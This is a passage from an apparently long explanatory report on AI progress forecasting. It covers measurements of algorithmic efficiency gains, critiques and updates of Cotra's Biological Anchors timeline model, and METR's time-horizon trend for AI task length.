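The training estimates above rely mostly on models that developers had already decided to build. A developer chooses how much compute and data to use, and may choose partly on the strength of its algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what this does to the 2024 language-model study. That study fitted the equation

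L = E + A ÷ (N·q_N)^α + B ÷ (D·q_D)^β

where L is loss, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns) and D is the amount of training data. The two q terms stand for how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data. Ho's team assumed that both grow exponentially with the calendar date, so that every lab has equally good algorithms at any given moment.

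In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that, among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Progress shared across the field raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, so the gap between developers was much larger than a year of shared progress.

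Whitfill therefore adds a term ε for how far a lab's algorithms are ahead of the average for the year. To keep the algebra short, he drops E and the parameter term and takes logarithms:

ln L = constant − β ln D − r × (years elapsed) − β × ε

Here r is the yearly fall in log loss due to general progress, and the rate of algorithmic progress is r ÷ β. Researchers can observe D and the date but not ε. If ε tends to rise or fall with D, the regression's estimate of D's effect will include the effect of ε.

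If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, perhaps because both depend on good engineers, the regression attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data. β is then too high, and the estimate understates algorithmic progress. If labs with better algorithms instead use less data, because they can beat their rivals without paying for more, data looks less useful than it is. β is then too low, and the estimate overstates progress. Whitfill finds both cases plausible and does not claim to know which is true.

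One comparison suggests that the 2024 study overstated the rate of algorithmic progress. The study estimated β at 0.04, while experiments that hold algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37. Because the rate is calculated by dividing by β, a value nine times too small would make progress look about nine times too fast. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of its models.

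Whitfill also ran simulations with the study's actual dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. The method returned 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed labs vary, but in his simulations an ordinary amount of correlation was enough to double the measured rate or cut it by more than half. Ho wrote that the criticism was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

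Estimating k within the Llama families avoids part of the problem, but the estimate then relies on only twelve models. An experiment in which the researcher sets the compute and the algorithm independently would be a better remedy.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

A 2024 study implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to identify the inventions responsible.

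The researchers began with ablations, replacing one component of a working model with an older version and measuring how much worse the model performed. They tested a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. Most changes had small effects. A newer way of encoding word positions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, by 1.67. Moving a normalization step to a different place in the network gave the biggest single gain, a factor of 1.87.

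The gains also overlapped. The baseline was an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, predicts that the modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute. In a direct comparison, it needed 7.9 times less. An old component may do more harm in a modern network than in the network it was designed for, so testing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Estimates made by multiplying a list of published improvements will overstate progress for the same reason.

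Including generous estimates of the gains from better data, better tokenizers (which split text into units) and mixture-of-experts designs (which run only part of the network for each word) brings the total to about 76×, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

The team's explanation for the missing gains is that some improvements grow with scale. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each:

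loss − 1.9 = A × (training compute)^−α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. At equal loss, the Transformer's compute advantage grows as compute to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Removing the Transformer's newer components lowered its exponent only to 0.089, so those components gave roughly the same benefit at every size.

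Algorithmic gains are scale-dependent when they grow with the amount of compute used. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that saves 2× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000× at 10²⁵. Testing such an algorithm at one scale therefore reveals little about how much compute it would save at another.

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and training data equally. Following the earlier advice wastes little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the change using published formulas, assuming that developers had followed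 the earlier advice.

Extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives:

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The paper reconstructs a total gain of 3,360× before rounding, or about 2.1× a year. Counted in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total and about 72% of the 22,000× in the 2024 study. The 6.5-fold gap between the two totals remains unexplained.

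The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these experiments was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3, and the LSTM curve has to extend about five orders of magnitude past the last measurement. Even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total becomes 485× if the true difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller than measured, and 35,860× if it is 25% larger. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since few people have tried to train large ones. Ho, working from an earlier version of the paper that extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, reported a total of more than 20,000×, which seemed to closely match the 2024 study. The current version stops at 2023 budgets and no longer shows that match.

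The claim that Transformers gain more at scale is better supported than any particular estimate of the multiplier. Other researchers had already found steeper scaling for Transformers in speech modelling, and the two changes still made up most of the total in each of the paper's sensitivity tests.

### How the reference algorithm sets the rate

If gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on which algorithm is used as the reference. Suppose developers settled on one mixture-of-experts Transformer and never improved it, but increased its training compute 4.1× a year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow about 63% a year, because larger runs keep widening the gap, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2×, making the rate of progress zero. A study that starts in 2012 uses old algorithms as its reference,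 so part of the yearly progress it measures may be the growing benefit of a single past switch rather than new invention.

Forecasts that multiply separate compute and software trends to get effective compute may count some compute growth twice. Under the relationship implied by the 63% figure, slowing compute growth from 4.1× to 2× a year would cut the measured gain over an LSTM to about 27%. A forecaster who expects chip supplies to tighten but leaves software progress at 3× a year would then overestimate software progress.

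*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of the idea, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In this model, progress eventually stops if compute is fixed, however good the research is. The paper treats the evidence against the standard model as conclusive, but results from networks this small don't justify that confidence. It also notes that researchers with fixed compute might avoid the stall by looking for algorithms that suit small training runs, as academic labs already do.

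### How much of the progress is better data

A rate of 10× a year implies a millionfold gain in six years. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and are quite similar in design, so it is hard to see how changes to the network could account for a gain that large. Two possible explanations are scale-dependent gains and much better training data.

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now heavily filter and rewrite their data, generate some of it with other models, and target it at the tasks they care about. They also pay a great deal for data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Distillation shows how large the effect of better data can be. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the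 abilities of the larger model it learned from and took about 3% of the compute to train. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A frontier developer has no better model to copy, so distillation can't make a new capability first arrive sooner in the same way.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than 10×, or around 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain 6× of this, better algorithms 5×, engineering for particular hardware 2.5× and better data 8×. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account could fit, and he describes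 himself as far from an expert. The example is still useful because a 600-fold fall in cost could be mistaken for rapid algorithmic progress when much of it may have other causes.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

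Using the newest text and the newest recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year. Over six years that compounds to about 15×, a third of the 44× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute savings. In Gundlach's ablations, too, the combined savings were well below the product of the separate ones.

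Patel and Han's largest training run used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, and they expect the balance between data and model recipes to shift at larger sizes. Careful filtering helps small models a lot because they have little room for useless text. Larger models can absorb more of it, and strict filtering may leave them with too little to train on. Many changes to model recipes are also meant to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. Most of the text collections come from the same web archive, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. If data has driven much of the past trend, whether the trend continues depends partly on how well synthetic text can replace what the web no longer supplies.

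Ho isn't sure that data explains everything either, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But he notes that models improved over 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can.

### Ho's best guess

In February 2026, Ho published a guess with Epoch AI that algorithmic progress is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is higher than the familiar 3× mainly because it includes post-training, where the evidence is weakest. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training without explaining it. An earlier Epoch analysis estimated the gain from switching to reasoning models at about 10×, but that was a one-time gain, and those models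 also cost more to run.

Ho also makes a comparison that avoids complicated statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how scores rise with compute in other GPT models, this gap implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. Experiments give lower estimates still, 2.1× for Gundlach and colleagues and 1.6× for Patel and Han, though both leave out post-training and start from small models. Estimates of 10× or more come mostly from tracking the least training compute needed to reach a fixed score, or from an ordinary regression that does not separate the effects of algorithms and compute well.

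The guess is therefore Ho's judgement about what the published studies miss. It is not independent of those studies, because he led both the 2024 language-model study and the Rosetta Stone paper. He also says his numbers might change from one day to the next. His interval ranges from the compute needed for a given capability halving once a year, at the low end, to halving about every two months.

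## One weak parameter in the Biological Anchors forecast

In 2020, when few people had measured algorithmic progress, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy combined these trends into a single forecast. Her Biological Anchors report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, and many people in AI safety adopted the forecast. Most forecasts, including Cotra's own, now give earlier dates. The usual explanation is that she set one input, the rate of algorithmic progress, much too low.

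Cotra wrote most of the report between May 2019 and July 2020. When she released it that September, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called her numerical estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphs without the rest of the report.

### The anchors and the other inputs

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. The answer depends on four inputs: how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms reduce that amount, how fast compute gets cheaper, and how much developers will spend on one training run.

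Nobody could measure the first input, so Cotra estimated it from biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and she proposed six ways to estimate the computation needed to produce something like it. The evolution anchor counts all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. It assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that their brains performed, on average, no more computation per second than a nematode worm's. The lifetime anchor counts only the computation one human brain performs between birth and age 32.

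The other four anchors assume that a transformative model would run at about the speed of a brain, and then ask how much experience it would need:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra called the middle term the horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but could take months for one that manages long projects. The three neural network anchors use horizons of up to 17 minutes, up to 12 days and up to 32 years. The number of data points depends on the number of parameters, through scaling laws measured on existing models. The genome anchor combines a long horizon with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

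The weights and compute requirements below come from Epoch AI's summary. The last two columns give Cotra's settings for how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute requirement and the most it can ever reduce that requirement.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 3 years | 100× |
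| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000× |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. She assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

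Together these inputs gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) summarised the same result as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

The anchors, which differ by 13 orders of magnitude, attracted much of the early criticism. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). But Scott Alexander, in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast date.

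### Where the rate came from

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 16 months. She described this trend as based on six models. Hernandez and Brown also reported that, on fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a class of optimisation problems halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

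Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Grace's 2013 survey of six fields. She chose not to examine it in detail, because most of it predated deep learning and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed. Instead, she relied on a colleague who knew the survey and thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then deliberately chose a slower rate. The researchers in both studies worked on narrow problems with clear tests, so they could aim directly at a better score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one. Progress would have to come from work on other systems, and might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Cotra used halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, or about 1.2× to 1.4× a year. Her fastest setting was slower than the 16-month trend, and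 her slowest was outside her colleague's range.

"I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," Cotra wrote, adding that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three. She saw "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the rate, and expected some readers to adjust it the other way. The assumption was still unexamined, since it applied a measurement from image classifiers to a very different kind of system. The model also used a single rate for each anchor, although the sources gave a range.

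### What the rate does over ten years

Later authors summarise Cotra's settings as about 1.3× a year. The table compares this rate with the unadjusted 16-month halving time and with the 3× a year that became standard after 2024. The last column shows how long it takes to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude if training compute also grows 2.8× a year, the rate that Alexander's figures imply for Cotra's model.

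| Algorithmic progress | Gain over ten years | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× a year | 14× | 21.6 |
| Halving every 16 months (1.68× a year) | 180× | 18.0 |
| 3× a year | 59,000× | 13.1 |

Cotra's decision to slow the rate accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 years between the top and bottom rows. The other 4.9 come from the difference between the rate for image classifiers in 2012–2019 and the later estimate for language models. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's figure unchanged, her date would still have been late by this standard.

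The calculation leaves out the last column of the anchor table, which limits how much algorithms could ever help. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra set this limit at 1,000×. At 1.3× a year, algorithms need 26 years to reach the limit, so leaving it out makes no difference at that rate. At 3× a year, they reach it in a little over six years. Compute then has to close the other nine orders of magnitude alone, which takes 20 years at 2.8× a year. Correcting the rate but keeping the limit would therefore bring the date forward by little more than one year, compared with 8.5 years if the limit is also removed. This is a simplified calculation and not a run of Cotra's spreadsheet, but it suggests that the rate and the limit were both weak, though discussions of the error usually mention only the rate.

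It is also unclear how wrong the rate was. The lower estimates from experiments, 2.1× and 1.6× a year, compound to about 1,700× and 100× over ten years. Byrnes's estimate for the core learning algorithms alone is the same as Cotra's. Her figure looks far too low mainly if better data and post-training count as algorithmic progress. A forecast of capability probably should count them, since they reduce the compute a developer needs.

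### What Davidson kept and what he changed

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was the next major version of the forecast. He kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress and her distribution for the compute requirement, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes as the most subjective of her three main factors. Davidson noted that most measurements in specific fields showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years, which he called conservative. He wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

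Elsewhere in the report, Davidson argued that AI would probably go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year. One of his reasons was that software was "already doubling roughly once per year". Over a decade, yearly doubling gives a gain of about 1,000×, while doubling every 2.5 years gives 16×. Davidson could defend using both, since the faster rate describes fields that researchers have measured and the slower one is a cautious guess about AGI, but he applied that caution only to the date.

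Davidson changed most of the other inputs. Cotra assumed spending on the largest training run would grow 3% a year once it reached about $200 billion, while Davidson let it grow 22% a year until it reached about 1% of world output. Rather than extend the past trend in chip prices, as Cotra did, he modelled hardware research, estimating that each doubling of total research spending had led to about five doublings of price-performance. Most importantly, he let partly capable AI speed up research and economic growth. These changes moved the median from 2053, his figure for Cotra's model, to 2043.

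The two forecasts, ten years apart, shared both the compute requirement and the algorithmic rate, so they were not independent estimates, even though they roughly agreed. Davidson's model could not have revealed an error in either input. Some reviewers thought his dates were too late, but Kannegieter presented him with five arguments for later ones and published them with his encouragement.

### Crox's update

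In early 2025, John Crox published the LessWrong update of Davidson's model described earlier. It moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. Crox gave a central scenario of 2027–28, an aggressive one of 2026 and a conservative one of 2035.

Crox made two changes. First, he raised the growth of effective compute to match Epoch's trends. In Davidson's model, each doubling of the researchers and computation that companies put into software gives 1.25 doublings of its efficiency. Crox kept that ratio and raised the growth of these inputs from 18% to 140% a year, so that efficiency would roughly triple each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

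The second change was Crox's own judgement about what AI could already do. He estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development (range 1–10%) and had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks took six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than automating 1% of them. Starting from 2.5%, Crox estimated that full automation would require 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, down from Davidson's 10³⁶.

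Davidson's numbers imply that AI would reach 1% automation at around 10³⁰ effective FLOP, so Crox was claiming that it had passed this milestone with a thousandth of the expected compute. He cited METR tests in which models matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task. He also reasoned that 1% automation would be worth about $500 a month to a researcher earning $500,000 a year, which he thought many would pay. Neither argument establishes what share of real research work AI could do, and Crox admitted the figure was hard to ground in data. The difference between 1% and 2.5% matters less to his result than whether the share was close to 1% at all.

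The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, the new requirement alone moved it to 2032, and together they moved it to late 2028. The growth rates account for about five of the eleven years if applied first, but only about three if applied after the new requirement. Crox credited them with about half of the shift, in line with the higher figure. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch's numbers. But Epoch's growth rates move the date only to late 2034, and the rest of the shift comes from Crox's estimate of automation.

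### Two sets of growth figures

Crox says effective compute was growing about 12× a year and that Davidson had assumed about 2.5× in his model. Alexander, drawing on Crox's work, gives 10.7× for actual growth and 3.6× for what Cotra and Davidson expected. Dividing each total by its rate of algorithmic progress shows where the estimates differ.

| | Training compute | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
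| Older models, Crox | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.5× |
| Older models, Alexander | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× |
| Epoch data, Crox | 4× | 3× | 12× |
| Epoch data, Alexander | 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× |

The two versions of the Epoch data are nearly the same. Crox used the low end of Epoch's direct measurement of growth in training compute, which is 4–5× a year. Alexander multiplied separate trends in spending, chip prices and the length of training runs, and got 3.6×. Over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the difference changes the date by about six months.

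The figures for the older models are further apart, and the difference would change the date by almost nine years. They probably differ because neither model had a single growth rate. In Cotra's model, spending after 2025 grows 1.41× a year and price-performance grows 1.32×, which multiply to 1.9×, the same as in Davidson's starting settings. Alexander's higher figure probably reflects the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025. Applying the earlier rate and then the later one comes close to her answer. Five years at 3.6× cover 2.8 of the twelve orders of magnitude, and the remaining 9.2 take 24 years at 2.4×, which gives 2049.

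By Alexander's figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the amount by which the forecast underestimated growth, measured in orders of magnitude. By Crox's, it accounts for just over half, and the rest comes from training compute growing faster than the model assumed. Alexander's figures therefore support the claim that a single input explains the error more strongly than Crox's do. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, and he attributes most of the remaining difference to longer training runs, which both had left out.

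### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He argued that developers would reach AGI by some route that used computation differently, so knowing how much 2020 methods would need was little help in predicting the date. He also pointed out that Cotra's median, thirty years away, fit Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always place strong AI about thirty years in the future.

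Karnofsky replied that Cotra had allowed for other routes. Once a brute-force method becomes affordable, somebody will probably use either that method or a cheaper one, so her estimate is a soft upper limit on the date. He also thought that past forecasts fitted Platt's law poorly, and noted that his own median was forty years. However, he was defending a weaker claim than the report made. Cotra had considered treating her probabilities as underestimates, but decided that other obstacles had the opposite effect and presented them as a rough central estimate.

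Alexander thinks events have mostly gone against Yudkowsky on method. The scaling laws have broadly held, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky had also guessed that a much larger GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. But Alexander gives him credit for expecting that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, since deep learning did pay off quickly.

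Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had never required a replacement for deep learning. His original text said that even a small change would undo the calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. He counted the move to reasoning models as such a change. A critic on LessWrong agreed, estimating that GPT-5 used less than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another user replied that the extra computation that reasoning models need soon costs more than hiring a person, so these models don't alter the long-run trend much.

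If algorithms improve 3× a year, the compute needed for a given result halves in under eight months, which easily meets Yudkowsky's condition. Part of the dispute is whether to call the error a wrong value for one parameter, as Alexander does, or a failure of the method, as Yudkowsky does. If Alexander is right, a forecaster can fix the model by measuring the rate better, but if Yudkowsky is right, the next large gain may come from something nobody is measuring.

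### Objections to the inputs

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law would continue. Alexander replies that every forecast has background conditions, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. He is more impressed by nostalgebraist's side remark that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had said she spent little time on it. Nostalgebraist had found the weak input, but took it as a reason to trust the results less and did not say that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was too low.

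Marius Hobbhahn, who had co-written the study of GPU price-performance, did say so, and he had two more years of data than Cotra. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and chip prices instead of distributions. Alexander agrees that distributions might have shown how much the forecast depended on these inputs. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

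Distributions would have helped only if they were wide enough. The 13-to-36-month range Cotra's colleague gave her implies a gain of between 10× and 600× over ten years. That range reflects what she knew much more honestly than a single number, but the later estimate of 59,000× is still about a hundred times its upper end. To include that estimate, she would have had to allow for her sources being unrepresentative as well as imprecise.

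In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander shared a comment by David Schneider-Joseph that raised a separate problem, and asked whether everyone had missed it. To estimate a machine's computing needs from the brain's, Cotra assumed that 2020 algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, plus or minus one. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of an Nvidia chip. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and Schneider-Joseph pointed out that they would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

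If Schneider-Joseph is right, the compute requirement has no real base year, although the model measures all algorithmic progress from 2020. This is a moderate problem if progress is slow, because twenty years at 1.3× a year comes to 190×, but at 3× a year it comes to about 3.5 billion×. An updated version of the model with a higher rate of algorithmic progress is therefore more sensitive to the choice of base year.

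### Alexander's defence and the reply to it

Alexander thinks the framework held up well because computation did drive progress, spending rose about as Cotra expected, and correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. In her defence, he notes that she had said she was least sure of this input. Kokotajlo's experience offers some support for Alexander's view. He has said that soon after Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he replaced the values he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030.

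The LessWrong critic who sided with Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. Rough estimates work when each input is within about a factor of two, because independent errors partly cancel. The product of five such inputs will typically be off by less than a factor of five. The critic argued that averaging can't produce a reliable estimate from guesses as far apart as a human lifetime and the whole of evolution, and that including the nematode calculation should have made readers doubt the rest. Yudkowsky similarly complained that if a model can give 2030 or 2050 depending on who sets the inputs, the answer comes from that person's intuition. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuition.

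The critic's rule of thumb does not cover growth rates, where an error much smaller than a factor of two can compound to several orders of magnitude over twenty years. The anchors are therefore less damaging than the critic suggests, and the neglected growth rate is more damaging. But Alexander's claim that one correction would have been enough holds only if the limits on algorithmic progress are also removed.

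The 2050 date may also prove less wrong than it looks. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effects, which in practice meant the world economy growing about ten times as fast as it does now. One EA Forum user who applied that definition strictly still had a median of about 2045. Alexander compares her date with current forecasts of AGI, which could arrive years before growth on that scale.

### Whether the date came first

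A reader of Alexander's retrospective suggested instead that social pressure may have more or less settled the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The reader was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people do, not of dishonesty. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra's 2022 update moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it mostly to thinking and talking with people rather than to events.

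Alexander answered that he had come to doubt this after looking into it. Hernandez and Brown's was practically the only study available, so Cotra had little choice of rate, and most of her other inputs turned out about right. The reader replied that the 2022 update shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable person could have reached an earlier date in 2020 by other means.

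Some evidence supports a milder version of the theory. Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra both tended to adjust forecasts conservatively because they felt that early dates carried a burden of proof, and that he did so more than she did. Cotra slowed the rate of algorithmic progress in her forecast, which fits that habit. On the other hand, several readers recall that 2050 seemed surprisingly soon in 2020 and that the report shortened their own timelines, so it was not a comfortable date. The theory is also hard to test, because it concerns what Cotra would have done with a number she didn't have. Her documented adjustment can explain part of the error without the theory.

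### A correction that few people read

Crox's post attracted little attention at first. One LessWrong user was surprised to find no discussion of it and noted that it had about a tenth as many upvotes as a recent fictional story of an AI takeover. The same user praised the post's reasoning but had not checked its logic in depth. Others said they had never seen it, and one found it only because a colleague sent a link. Crox partly blamed the site's ranking, saying it rarely shows new posts that don't get votes early. Alexander's retrospective brought the correction to a much larger audience about a year later.

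## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

Cotra, Davidson and Crox each had to guess how much effective compute would be enough for the AI they were forecasting. Since March 2025, forecasters have also been able to extrapolate a trend in what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) ranked tasks by how long they take a skilled person and found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

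METR published the study, and its chart spread widely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought many people first encountered the case for taking AI seriously through this benchmark. The article also reports that the AI Futures Project called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four file names is a script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to write custom GPU code that makes a trading simulator 30 times faster. A program scores every attempt.

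METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, more than 800 attempts in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

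Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the model therefore has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the model succeeds on about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon. The same curve makes the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but nobody can check that figure. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the study's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks.

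A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

### The seven-month trend

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, an increase of nearly twelve doublings. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

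Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than the horizon of any single model. If their tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's measured horizon is too long, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift forecast dates by only 23 months, the time 3.3 doublings take at the measured rate.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a month of working time (167 hours), and gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. Using only models from 2024 and early 2025 moved the date to 2027 or even late 2026, but the data included just seven frontier models from that period. The 80% interval accounts for noise in the data but not for changes in the trend or differences between the test tasks and real work, which the researchers thought accounted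 for most of their uncertainty.

They tried to measure that difference by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. The team also tested models on real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the code's maintainers did, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a newcomer can do in two hours than to what an experienced employee can.

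Time horizons also vary between fields. Later work by METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons double every seven months, a hundredfold difference equals nearly four years of progress.

### Faster growth since 2024

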